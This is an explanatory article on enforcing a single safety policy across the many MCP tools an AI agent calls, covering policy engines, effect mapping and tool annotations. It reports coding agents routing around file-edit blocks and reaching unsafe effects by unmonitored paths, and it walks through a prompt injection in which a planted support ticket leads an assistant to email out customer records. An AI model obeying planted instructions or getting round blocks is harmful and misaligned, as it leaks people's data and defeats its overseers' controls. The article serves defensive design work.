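# Enforcing one safety policy across the many external tools an AI agent uses

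## How do agents use external tools, and what would a single safety policy for them look like?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions outside the model that read or change something, for example by querying a database, sending mail or running a command. The model itself produces only text, so it can act only through these tools. One agent often uses tools from several makers. A company might connect its assistant to a mail service, another firm's chat service and a database tool written in-house. The company will also have rules about what the assistant may do, such as that customer records may leave the company only with approval, and it would like to write each rule once. But each tool has its own names, arguments, permissions and side effects, so software that enforces the rule has to recognise a breach in many different forms.

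The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is the best-measured case. In July 2026, the MCP project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also cites a count of more than 21,000 MCP endpoints open to the public internet by May 2026.

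### An invented company with five tools

Take a company, invented for the purpose, whose assistant has these tools:

- `send_email(to, body)` sends a mail message.
- `post_message(channel_id, text)` posts text in a chat channel.
- `create_gist(content, public)` stores a piece of text on a code-sharing site, with a setting for whether the site lists it publicly.
- `run_query(sql)` runs a query on the company's database, written in the query language SQL.
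- `run_shell(command)` runs any command on a computer.

The company's policy is that customer records may leave the company only after a person approves.

Tools like the last one exist on the public internet. In scans during July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers there and found 687 tools on them that offered shell commands with no access controls.

### The path of one call

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to mail the total of March's sales to the company's outside accountant. Three pieces of software take part besides the model. The host is the application that runs the model and deals with the user; the code editor Visual Studio Code can be one. A tool server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls, on the same machine or across the internet. Inside the host, a client holds the connection to each server. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes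 it, the exchange then runs like this:

1. The host sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a manifest for every tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. A manifest may also carry annotations, optional hints such as "read-only".
2. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and puts it before the model, along with the employee's request.
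3. The model emits the name of a tool and a set of arguments, here `run_query` with an SQL statement that adds up March's sales.
4. The host intercepts this output, finds the server that offers the tool and forwards the call in a `tools/call` message.
5. The server runs the query and returns the result. The host adds it to the conversation and the model carries on, this time with a call to `send_email`.

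Without its version fields, the message for that second call would look roughly like this:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
            "arguments": {"to": "kim@accountants.example",
                          "body": "Total sales for March: 48,210"}}}
```

Up to step 4, this call has had no effect outside the host. The model has written text that names a tool, and a program can still inspect that text and block the call. The people who build the host decide whether any program does so. Microsoft engineers, introducing their own policy layer in April 2026, pointed out that MCP has no built-in point where software checks a call against a policy before the server executes it.

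The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page lists enforcing security policies among the host's duties, but MCP doesn't supply the mechanism for doing so. MCP's *Specification* (2025) says that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The "must" is in lower case, and by the document's own convention only a capitalised MUST is binding. The current rules, in MCP's *Tools* (2026), say that a person SHOULD always be able to deny a call.

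The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what concerns it, so the mail server in the example receives nothing to show that a line in `body` came from the customer database a minute earlier. MCP has also had no sessions since its July 2026 version. Each request carries its own tool name, arguments and version information, but not the earlier calls. If the missing check is to judge a call by earlier ones, it has to keep its own record of them.

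### Web APIs, function calling and MCP

None of this is unique to MCP. An ordinary web API is a set of addresses where one program can request data or actions from another. A programmer reads the documentation, decides which requests to send and when, and fixes those decisions in code. With function calling, the developer gives a model a list of function descriptions, the model outputs a function name and arguments, and the developer's code makes the call. MCP standardises how the host finds out which functions exist and how the call reaches the program that performs it, both of which function calling leaves to each developer. An MCP server may well use an ordinary web API to carry out the call. Padilla attributes much of MCP's spread to how little work it takes to expose an existing database, shell or cloud service through an MCP server.

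With a shared protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), N hosts and M tools need N + M connectors instead of the N × M that custom integration takes, so three hosts and three tools need six instead of nine (Schlapbach, 2026, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*). The drawback for a safety policy is that an MCP host can pick up a tool at run time that none of its developers has ever looked at, whereas whoever wrote a custom connector had at least studied the tool and could build a check into the connector.

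*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes MCP from web APIs partly on the grounds that MCP keeps a session open. The July 2026 version of MCP has made that distinction obsolete. The paper's other distinction still holds. With a web API, a developer determines the sequence of requests in advance, whereas with MCP the model determines it as it goes, based on the text in its context.

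### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

The simplest way to apply the policy would be to write it into the model's instructions. Microsoft's engineers tested a similar approach with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. With safety instructions in the prompt as the only protection, they measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%, which they describe as more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios. The exact rate deserves little weight because this was a small internal test by a company presenting its own remedy.

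Text from tools and text from the user reach the model through the same channel. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Suppose the invented company keeps its support tickets in the database, and anyone can file one. Without breaking into anything, an attacker files a ticket that tells the assistant to email the customer table to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the week's tickets, `run_query` returns them all, and the model could then emit a `send_email` call containing the customer table. Padilla traces a family of weaknesses to the way agents treat tool descriptions and retrieved content as trusted context and then generate arguments for code that runs. He also notes that Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the attack through tool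 outputs, and that researchers knew of it before MCP existed.

Security engineers would call the assistant in this position a confused deputy, a program that holds authority from one party and mistakenly uses it on behalf of another. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler with permission to write in a system directory that also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user had no right to touch that file. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes what is in effect a modern instance. Users of the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub gave its tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read from a private repository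 and publish the contents in a public one. This sort of failure is hard to catch with permissions alone because each operation was within the user's rights.

One response is to grant fewer permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists least privilege among its eight design principles. The notes in *Protection of Information* paraphrase it as giving a principal (the person or program that holds the permissions) only the privileges it legitimately needs. The NSA's guidance applies this to MCP and advises denying an agent's processes access to any file system, data file or internal network they don't need. In the example, the company should probably take `run_shell` away from an assistant that only reports on sales and tickets. That would limit the damage an injected instruction can do, but it doesn't settle the policy question, because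 the assistant needs `run_query` and `send_email` for its ordinary work, and access to those two tools is enough to leak the customer table.

A single safety policy therefore has to check every tool call an agent makes, including later calls to a tool that a person has already approved. This follows Saltzor and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a later commentary, calls it the core of access control today. MCP's rules for tool servers include a small example. A server that manages shopping carts may give the model an identifier for a cart, which the model passes back in later calls. The maintainers advise authenticated servers not to accept the identifier as proof of access, and to verify the caller's right to that cart each time. Speed is not much of an obstacle, at least for simple rules.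 In their own benchmarks, Microsoft's engineers measured less than a millisecond per check for typical rule sets, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

Another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, covers calls that nobody foresaw. A system should refuse access unless the policy permits it, so a tool unknown to the policy's writers stays unusable until somebody gives a reason to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that preventing all unauthorised use is difficult because it is a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

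### The policy as a function

What the check computes can be put exactly. Let *u* be the user for whom the agent acts, let *c* be the call, that is, a tool name with its arguments, and let *h* be the history, the list of earlier calls and their results together with any approvals a person has given. A policy is a function

*P*(*u*, *c*, *h*) → allow, refuse, change, or ask a person.

The program that computes the policy's answer is called a policy engine. "Allow" lets the call go through unchanged, and "refuse" blocks it. "Change" replaces the call with another, *c′*, such as the same email with the customers' names removed. "Ask" holds the call until a person decides, and that decision is then added to *h*. Microsoft's toolkit has three of these answers, which it calls allow, deny and require approval.

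The last answer is an old idea too. Saltzer and Schroeder called it a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. An engine could meet the example policy by asking for approval of every call, but the employees would soon be approving calls without reading them. A usable policy therefore has to require approval only for calls that might send customer records out.

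The definition includes the history because the call alone often doesn't show whether the policy allows it. Suppose the assistant posts "4471 Harbour Road" to a chat channel shared with a supplier. The policy allows this if the address came from the company's list of its own offices but forbids it if the address came from the customer table, even though the two calls are identical. The 1975 paper describes this kind of control as putting strings on information. For example, a person may give income figures to a tax adviser but want to stop the adviser from passing them on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems could do this at the time, and their mechanisms were incomplete. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit did not yet connect sequences of calls that were each allowed on their own.

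### Effects and tool names

The company's policy is an effect-level policy, a rule over effects and data that names no tool. An effect is what a call does in the world, such as sending data out or deleting a record, whichever tool does it. A tool-level rule refers to one tool's name and arguments, such as "refuse `send_email` when the address in `to` is outside the company, unless a person has approved." The tool-level rule is much easier to run because everything it needs is in the tool-call message, but it fails in two ways in the example. It holds up the harmless sales total on its way to the accountant, and it doesn't cover `post_message`. Tool names are also unreliable identifiers, because MCP requires them to be unique only within one server. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the host has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix.

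To run an effect-level policy, the engine first has to translate. Write *E*(*c*, *h*) for the set of effects that call *c* would have after history *h*, and *R* for the rule the managers wrote. Then

*P*(*u*, *c*, *h*) = *R*(*u*, *E*(*c*, *h*), *h*).

The managers write *R* once and can leave it unchanged when the company adds a sixth tool, but *E* has to change because somebody must work out what the new tool does with each combination of arguments it accepts. This is fairly easy for an email with a customer's address in the body and an outside recipient in `to`, but what `run_shell("./sync.sh")` does depends on what the script contains.

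## Why does one rule become a different rule for every tool?

A policy engine that works with effects has little information about what a call will do. In MCP, it receives the call as a tool name and a set of arguments. Two tools that do the same thing may have different names and arguments, while calls to tools that do quite different things can look identical.

### Names, argument types and units

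Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, and others included `execute_query` (11), `send_message` (9) and `execute_command` (8). One `send_message` might post to a team's internal chat while another texts a customer's phone, and a rule about `send_message` would apply equally to both. Similar tools can also have different names. The survey lists more than twenty names for tools related to web search, including `google_search` and `brave_web_search`. *SecureGARD* (2026), a proposal for a policy layer between agents and tools, concludes that rules written directly over tool interfaces carry over poorly from one set of tools to another.

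Even a well-formed call can show almost nothing about what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol maintainers' sample request for the July 2026 version calls a tool named `search` with the argument `"q": "otters"`. The tool could search the employee's own mailbox, or it could send the query outside the company to a search engine.

Tools take different types of arguments. `send_email` takes an address, and the part after the @ usually shows whether the recipient is outside the company. `post_message` takes a channel number, so the engine has to get the channel's member list from the chat service to check whether it includes anyone outside the company.

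Mistakes about units are worse because they leave no trace. Suppose one payment tool takes an amount in euros and another in cents, and both input schemas declare a whole number. The company wants approval for payments above €100. An engine that reads the first tool's 5000 as cents lets €5,000 through, and one that reads the second tool's 5000 as euros holds up a payment of €50. A careful description would give the unit. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools on 100 servers and found that 65% of the tool descriptions covered only the basic function. Argument descriptions were better, with 77% giving some constraint on use, but about 10% were empty.

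### Typed requests and free text

`send_email` does one kind of thing, and each of its arguments has a fixed role. `run_shell` takes a single piece of text, which can be a command to send an email, delete a folder or start another program. The tool's name shows the engine only that the agent is trying to run something. `run_query` lies in between, since SQL is a much smaller language than a command shell but can still be used to either count rows or delete them.

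Such tools are a minority. Shi and colleagues classed 5.0% of the tools they studied as terminal execution and 7.1% as database access, though some of the database tools may well take a typed request instead of raw SQL. They found these capabilities on servers for many purposes, so a company can't avoid them just by staying away from developer tools.

Tools also differ in how much one call does. The test environment in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) includes an office tool that completes one task and a batch version, `complete_tasks`, that completes several. If a policy allows ten changes an hour and the engine counts each call as one change, a single call to the batch tool could make a hundred changes and use up only one of the ten.

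### Side effects and accounts

Two calendar tools might both offer `update_event(event_id, time)`. One changes the entry and does nothing else, while the other also mails every attendee, including those at other companies. The interface is the same for both. (A manifest may also misdescribe its tool outright, which is a separate problem.)

Kovalenko and Redchych deal with this by attaching one of four effects to every tool, whatever its name:

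| Effect | Office tools | Shop tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | estimate delivery |
| Read: looks at data, changes nothing | find events | search products |
| Write: makes a change that someone can correct later | move an event | add to cart |
| Destructive: makes a change that nobody can take back | send email, delete event | place order, refund |

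They classify a tool by the consequences of using it. Sending an email merely adds an entry to the sender's mailbox, but they count it as destructive because nobody can undo other people having seen it. A rule such as "ask before any destructive call" then applies unchanged to the calendar and the shop. When they trained small models to ask for confirmation without showing them the labels that declare each tool's effects, the models tied the habit to tool names and lost much of it on unfamiliar tools.

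Four effects are too few for the invented company's policy. Sending an email and refunding an order fall into the same class, although only the email is likely to carry customer records out of the company. A product search counts as a read, but if an outside shop runs the search, that shop receives whatever the agent types.

What a call does also depends on the account it runs under, so a tool's effects under one account may not be the same under another. The SQL statement `DELETE FROM tickets` fails under a read-only database account and empties the table under an administrator's. `run_query` may use a read-only account while `run_shell` uses an employee's saved logins. Microsoft's survey describes an agent system that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, and permission for the MCP server doesn't imply permission in the browser. A draft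 of the MCP specification also allows a server to show different resources to callers with different permissions.

### The form of results

The engine has to read results too, because they are part of the history *h*. `run_query` returns rows, and a column headed `customer_name` is easy to recognise. A customer's address is harder to recognise in the paragraphs of prose that a support-ticket search may return. A tool can declare the structure of its results in an output schema, but only 234 of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined did so.

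Failures can also be hard to recognise. MCP has an error flag, but Microsoft's researchers found that servers often leave it off and describe the failure in text. A language model judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without the flag contained errors. Ordinary use probably produces fewer errors, since a model also wrote the test calls and the testers lacked the logins that many servers need. Unflagged errors can still defeat a policy. For example, the company might let a file go out once a `redact_file` tool has removed the customers' names. If the redaction fails and the failure appears only in the text of the result, an engine that relies on the flag records a success and lets the original file leave.

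### Routes that bypass the tool list

Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources, which are pieces of data with an address, and prompts, which are reusable templates (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *MCP-38*). The same file might be available both through a `read_file` tool and as a resource. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification gives resources their own request, `resources/read`, so an engine that inspects only `tools/call` messages misses any file read as a resource. An earlier version of the specification reserved ordinary web addresses for resources that the host can fetch directly from the web, bypassing the server. The gap is small in practice so far, since only 112 of the servers in Microsoft's survey (7.6%) reported any resources.

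Many hosts have built-in tools for editing files, running commands and fetching web pages, and these don't need a tool server. If a company sends all its MCP traffic through a gateway, a proxy between hosts and tool servers, the gateway can refuse a file-writing tool, but the host's own file editor will still work. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents such a gateway, acknowledges that the gateway governs only the tools routed through it. It includes a program that scans a host's configuration and reports an error if a built-in shell, file or web tool overlaps with the gateway's.

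*Metis* (2026) checks one change of state along five routes: a built-in write tool, the shell, a second name for a tool, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. Its permission check gave the right answer in all ten cases, one permitted and one forbidden for each route. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the designers had listed the five routes in advance. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) applies one policy to clicks on a screen, web API requests, tool calls and code that the model writes, but each new channel needs its own interception point and its own translator into the common format.

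Agents find other routes to a blocked action. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), three coding models got round a block on editing a file in 87 to 94 of 100 simulated sessions each. An explicit written rule stopped two of the models entirely and cut the third to 13. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents behind an enforced gate tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. But a gate can block only the routes it monitors. With *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies inside the operating system, agents still completed 28 of 106 unsafe tasks without triggering a policy, in some cases because they reached the same effect by a path the system did not monitor.

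### The map from calls to effects

*E*(*c*, *h*), the map from calls to effects, captures all these differences. The engine has only somebody's approximation of this map, *Ê*, and decides by applying the managers' rule *R* to *Ê*. The approximation has to cover every call, meaning every tool with every combination of arguments it accepts. An email body can contain any text, so *Ê* has to be a program rather than a list of calls.

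It can go wrong in two ways:

- An effect is missing when it belongs to *E*(*c*, *h*) but not to *Ê*(*c*, *h*). If the rule forbids that effect, the engine allows a harmful call.
- An effect is in excess when it belongs to *Ê*(*c*, *h*) but not to *E*(*c*, *h*). If the rule forbids that effect, the engine blocks useful work or troubles a person for nothing.

One call can have both problems. If *R* only becomes stricter as effects are added, an engine can rule out harm by overestimating the call's effects. In the extreme case, it assigns every effect to every call, and under the example policy it then asks a person about everything. Security alone is therefore easy to achieve, but it is hard to achieve while still letting the assistant do its job.

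*AIRGuard* (2026) gives one concrete version of *Ê*. It turns each call into four parts: a capability from a fixed vocabulary, a target, an expected effect and the piece of content that most directly led the agent to propose the call. The email to the accountant would become something like "send a message", `kim@accountants.example`, "text leaves the company" and the employee's request. If a planted support ticket had prompted the email, the last part would point to the ticket. A rule can then refer to these parts instead of the tool's name. But the rule is only as reliable as the translation, because an entry in the wrong category introduces an error before the engine checks any rule.

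### Why no procedure can work this out for arbitrary code

For `run_shell`, an exact *Ê* is impossible in general. Suppose a procedure could always determine correctly whether running a given command would send customer records out. Take any program *p* that only computes and can't reach the network, and build a command that runs *p* until it finishes, then mails the customer table to an outside address. This command sends records out exactly when *p* finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

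The result rules out only a procedure that is exact for every command. A procedure can still be exact for many commands and assume the worst about the rest. The result also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but checking every state a real computer could get into is far from feasible.

The effects of a command depend on things that its text doesn't contain, so a policy engine may not be able to judge `./sync.sh` even by reading the script. If the script copies a folder to a supplier's server, the engine also has to check what is in the folder when the script runs. A command that was harmless on Monday can cause a breach on Tuesday if a colleague has since saved a customer list in that folder. The problem is milder in SQL, where an engine can often tell which tables a statement reads, but not whether a column called `notes` contains customers' addresses.

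### One policy written five times

The company could give up on a general map and write a separate rule for each of its five tools. For each tool, the engine would ask a person when the condition in the second column holds.

| Tool | Ask a person if | What the rule misses | What it holds up for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | an address in `to` is outside the company | records mailed to an inside address that forwards to a supplier | the March sales total for the accountant |
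| `post_message` | the channel has outside members | records posted a day before an outsider joins and reads back | "running ten minutes late" to a supplier |
| `create_gist` | `public` is true | records in an unlisted text, which is still on another firm's computers | a public code sample |
| `run_query` | the SQL contains the word `customers` | a saved query called `march_orders` that returns customers' names | a count of customers |
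| `run_shell` | the command contains the name of a program that sends data | `./sync.sh`, if the script itself does the sending | a download of public exchange rates |

The managers' policy had two conditions, that the data are customer records and that they leave the company. None of the five rules tests both. Four check only whether data are leaving, which is why they hold up so many harmless calls. The `run_query` rule checks only whether the data are customer records. An employee may be entitled to see those records, in which case any breach would come with a later call.

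Each rule also depends on a different outside fact. The rule for `send_email` depends on where internal addresses forward to, and the rule for `post_message` on who belongs to a channel and who may join it. `create_gist` depends on what the code-sharing site does with unlisted text, `run_query` on how the database is laid out, and `run_shell` on the contents of files. Different people look after these things and can change them without telling whoever wrote the rules. The table also leaves out that, if an outside company runs the model, customer records from `run_query` go to that company as soon as the host adds the query result to the conversation. The managers have to decide whether that counts as leaving.

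Making a rule stricter moves cases from the third column to the fourth. Asking about every gist, for example, would close the gap for unlisted text but hold up every harmless snippet. For `run_shell`, a longer list of program names would help less than one might expect. Chen and Lin (2026) found in *One Goal, Many Commands* that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands failed to fully block the operation they targeted, because such lists match how a command is written, while the harm comes from what it does.

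### An illustration with 40 tools

The numbers in this illustration are assumed. A company connects 40 tools, and a careful engineer works out the effects of each one, getting each tool right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole map is right is then

0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.45.

So the map contains at least one mistake more often than not, even though the engineer is right about any given tool 98% of the time. To be 95% sure that the whole map is correct, the company would need the engineer to be right about each tool 99.87% of the time. Forty tools is a modest number. Most of the servers in Microsoft's survey had four or fewer, so ten such servers could supply up to 40, but GitHub's server alone had 91. With 91 tools, the chance that the whole map is correct falls to 16%.

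The weakest assumption is that mistakes are independent. An engineer who misunderstands how one service counts money will probably get all its payment tools wrong together. When mistakes cluster like this, a map with the same average accuracy is more likely to be perfect, but an imperfect map has more mistakes on average. The illustration also counts all mistakes equally, although a missing effect on a tool that only reads the date hardly matters.

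### The growing share of tools that act

How much a mistake matters depends on what the tools can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined what tools on public MCP servers can do. The study began with 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and narrowed them to 19,388 verified servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into three kinds: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending mail. To check the labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

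Stein measured usage by monthly downloads from two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of this usage rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers from registered companies it rose from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects don't explain the trend. Action tools are still only 36% of all published tools, and the shift is in which ones people download.

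A download shows only that someone installed a server, however, and Stein had no record of the calls that followed. He also counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, and his figures leave out servers that run remotely. He acknowledges that the data may mostly show what developers try out. The data are much better evidence for the direction of the trend than for the claim that 65% of what agents do is action.

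The number of public tools has also grown quickly, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later. Over the same period, the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578, so confusing cents with euros is becoming a more expensive mistake. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding tool rose from 6% to 62%. If agents can produce tools this easily, the people who have to work out the tools' effects may well fall behind.

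General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. This finding is less reliable, because people agreed with the model's generality labels only 72% of the time, and agreement was only fair after correcting for chance. It still matters for mapping a rule onto tools, because one permission on a general-purpose tool can cover both safe and harmful actions. Stein compares a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, which has a clear use and a clear risk, with a browser tool, which can download either a file the user needs or malware.

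## What do tool manifests declare, and what do they leave out?

The easiest source for *Ê*, the policy engine's approximation of what each call does, is the manifest, which the host already fetches from the server. If manifests described effects accurately and in common terms, the company could apply the managers' rule to a tool that none of its engineers had studied. MCP has a few fields meant for roughly this purpose, but none covers what data a tool handles or who receives it, and many servers leave them out.

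### The manifest, field by field

A manifest for the invented company's `create_gist` might look like this:

```
{"name": "create_gist",
 "title": "Create a gist",
 "description": "Stores a piece of text on the code-sharing site.",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"content": {"type": "string"},
                  "public":  {"type": "boolean"}},
   "required": ["content"]},
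 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false,
                 "destructiveHint": false,
                 "idempotentHint": false,
                 "openWorldHint": true}}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification defines these fields as follows:

- `name` is the identifier that the model uses to call the tool. The optional `title` and `icons` are for display to people.
- `description` is free text, so a policy engine would need a language model of its own to extract effects from it.
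- `inputSchema` lists the arguments and marks which ones the caller must supply. Since July 2026, servers may use every feature of JSON Schema, the standard language for such lists, including conditions that link one argument to another. JSON Schema has no keyword for units such as euros or cents.
- `outputSchema`, which is optional, gives the structure of the result.
- `annotations`, also optional, holds hints about the tool's behaviour.

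A host can check arguments and results against the tool's input and output schemas because both pass through the host. The specification requires servers to return results that fit a declared output schema and recommends that clients verify this. The host can't check the description or annotations this way because they concern what happens on the server.

A schema can also mark an argument to be copied into a header of the web request, so that a gateway can act on its value without parsing the whole message. The specification's example is the region where a database query should run. The recipient in `to` would be the most useful argument to expose for the company's policy, but the specification advises against marking personal data this way because every machine along the route can read the headers.

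### The four behavioural hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added annotations in March 2025. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the MCP blog by an MCP maintainer and engineers from GitHub and AWS, describes the four hints as a basic vocabulary of risk. Each hint is true or false, and a server may omit any of them. The definitions below follow MCP's Python software kit, and the last column follows the post.

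| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent | What a host can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | if true, skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive changes and doesn't only add things | true | if true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | if true, retry after a failure |
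| `openWorldHint` | the tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | true | if true, examine the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. If a tool has no annotations, a host should assume that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. These cautious defaults make *Ê*, in the notation above, an overestimate.

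Honest tool authors would probably give `send_email`, `post_message` and `create_gist` identical hints, because all three change something, only add to what is there, have a further effect when repeated and can reach outside parties. A single rule can therefore cover all three without naming them. A rule that requires approval for destructive calls could miss them, though. Sending an email deletes and overwrites nothing, so the tool's author can fairly set `destructiveHint` to false. MCP has no hint for irreversible acts, which is what Kovalenko and Redchych meant by "destructive".

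The company would do better to ask about every tool whose `openWorldHint` isn't false. That rule would cover all three tools, along with a web search that sends a customer's name to an outside search engine. It would also delay the March sales total, as the hand-written rule for `send_email` did.

Tool authors can reasonably disagree about how to set some of the hints. The Python kit gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one, but many tools fall in between. Hungerford and colleagues point out that "external" might mean outside the corporate network or just outside the local machine. The read-only hint has a similar problem. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the C# kit's documentation, defines a tool as read-only if it doesn't create, update or delete anything in any system. A search tool whose server keeps a record of every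 query would fail this definition but arguably pass the Python one.

An annotation also applies to a tool as a whole, so it has to cover the worst call the tool accepts. If `run_query` uses an account that can delete rows, an honest author has to mark it as possibly destructive, and a host that follows the hint will ask for confirmation even for a query that only counts rows. For `run_shell`, the accurate values are the defaults.

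The hints also give a host too little information to recover when a payment call times out and the host can't determine whether the money was sent. The idempotent hint can at most indicate that repeating the call is safe. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) note in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the hints include no key by which the payment service could recognise a repeated request, no way to check whether the first attempt went through, and no description of how to reverse it. A tool's author can put these in the input schema or the description, but the host's developers then have to learn them separately for each tool.

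### How many tools carry the hints

Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools, all of which had the three required fields, `name`, `description` and `inputSchema`. Optional fields were much rarer. Only 325 tools (17.5%) had annotations, 160 had a title and none had icons. Another 322 used `execution`, a field for long-running tasks that the July 2026 version removed. Free text didn't make up for the missing annotations. Shi and colleagues found that only 7.0% of tool descriptions and 1.8% of argument descriptions mentioned security restrictions, access limits or how to avoid misuse.

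Trofimov and Novikov carried out a much larger census, using a snapshot of the official MCP registry from 27 July 2026, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no internet address to query, so reading their manifests would have meant running their code. The researchers sent a `tools/list` request to the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and most of the rest failed to connect. The researchers recorded the hints for the 98,291 tools returned, without calling any of them.

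In the census, 74.0% of the tools carried at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 44,227 tools, or 45.0% of the total, and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%. This is still far higher than the share Shi and colleagues found, but the difference is not evidence of growth because the samples were different. Theirs consisted of the GitHub projects with the most stars, while the census covered servers that anyone could reach over the internet.

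A hint may be present but carry no information. The destructive hint appeared on 65.8% of all tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. Without the large publisher, these figures are similar, at 11.7% and 3.2%. The low 3.1% doesn't show that few tools can do damage, because the tools without annotations presumably include some destructive ones. Stein classed 36% of published tools as action tools, although many actions destroy nothing.

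Many authors seem to have given the hints some thought. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of values. But on the typical server that used hints, a single combination covered about four-fifths of the tools.

### What "ask before anything not declared safe" would do

Suppose the company counts a tool as safe only if its `readOnlyHint` is true, and sets its host to ask a person before calling any other tool. The census figures put limits on how many tools that covers but don't give the exact number.

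Excluding the large publisher, 26.0% of tools are marked read-only and also have a destructive hint, and a further 11.7% have a destructive hint but aren't marked read-only. Since 52.8% have at least one hint, another 15.1% (52.8 − 26.0 − 11.7) have a hint other than the destructive one, and any number of these might be marked read-only. The share of tools declared safe is therefore between 26.0% and 41.1%, and the host would ask about the other 59% to 74%.

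The same arithmetic gives the share of tools that would trigger a question under two looser rules:

| Rule | All 98,291 tools | Without the large publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Ask unless declared read-only | 39–47% | 59–74% |
| Ask unless declared read-only or non-destructive | 29–37% | 50–66% |
| Ask only if declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

With the large publisher again excluded, the host would stop at roughly 18 to 23 tools for each one declared destructive under the strictest rule, mostly because annotations are missing. The loosest rule would rarely interrupt, but it would let through every tool with no annotations (47.2% of the total), even though these count as destructive under MCP's defaults.

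These are shares of tools, not calls. A company that uses a few well-annotated servers would see far fewer questions, while one that relies on a single unannotated server would see one at every call.

Even the strictest rule would fail to enforce the company's policy, because it allows read-only tools that send queries outside, such as web search. The most common combination of hints in the census marks a tool as read-only and open-world, and 39.9% of all tools have it. Without the large publisher, the share drops to 7.3%, though other combinations can also mark a tool as both.

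### Whether an untrusted hint is worth having

Everything so far assumes the hints are true. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Python kit is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's annotations. Each host decides which servers to trust.

People involved in designing MCP argued over this from the start. Hungerford and colleagues recount that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. As a compromise, the project made every annotation a hint that clients distrust by default, and let each client decide how much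 weight to give it.

The defaults make Hosmer's position stronger than it may seem. They already describe the worst case, so a server's declarations can only make a host less cautious, by marking a tool as read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat or closed to the outside world. Each of these declarations removes an effect from *Ê*, so the engine misses a real effect if the declaration is false. A dishonest operator has good reason to make such a declaration. A warning such as `destructiveHint: true` is safe to believe from any server, but it adds nothing to the default.

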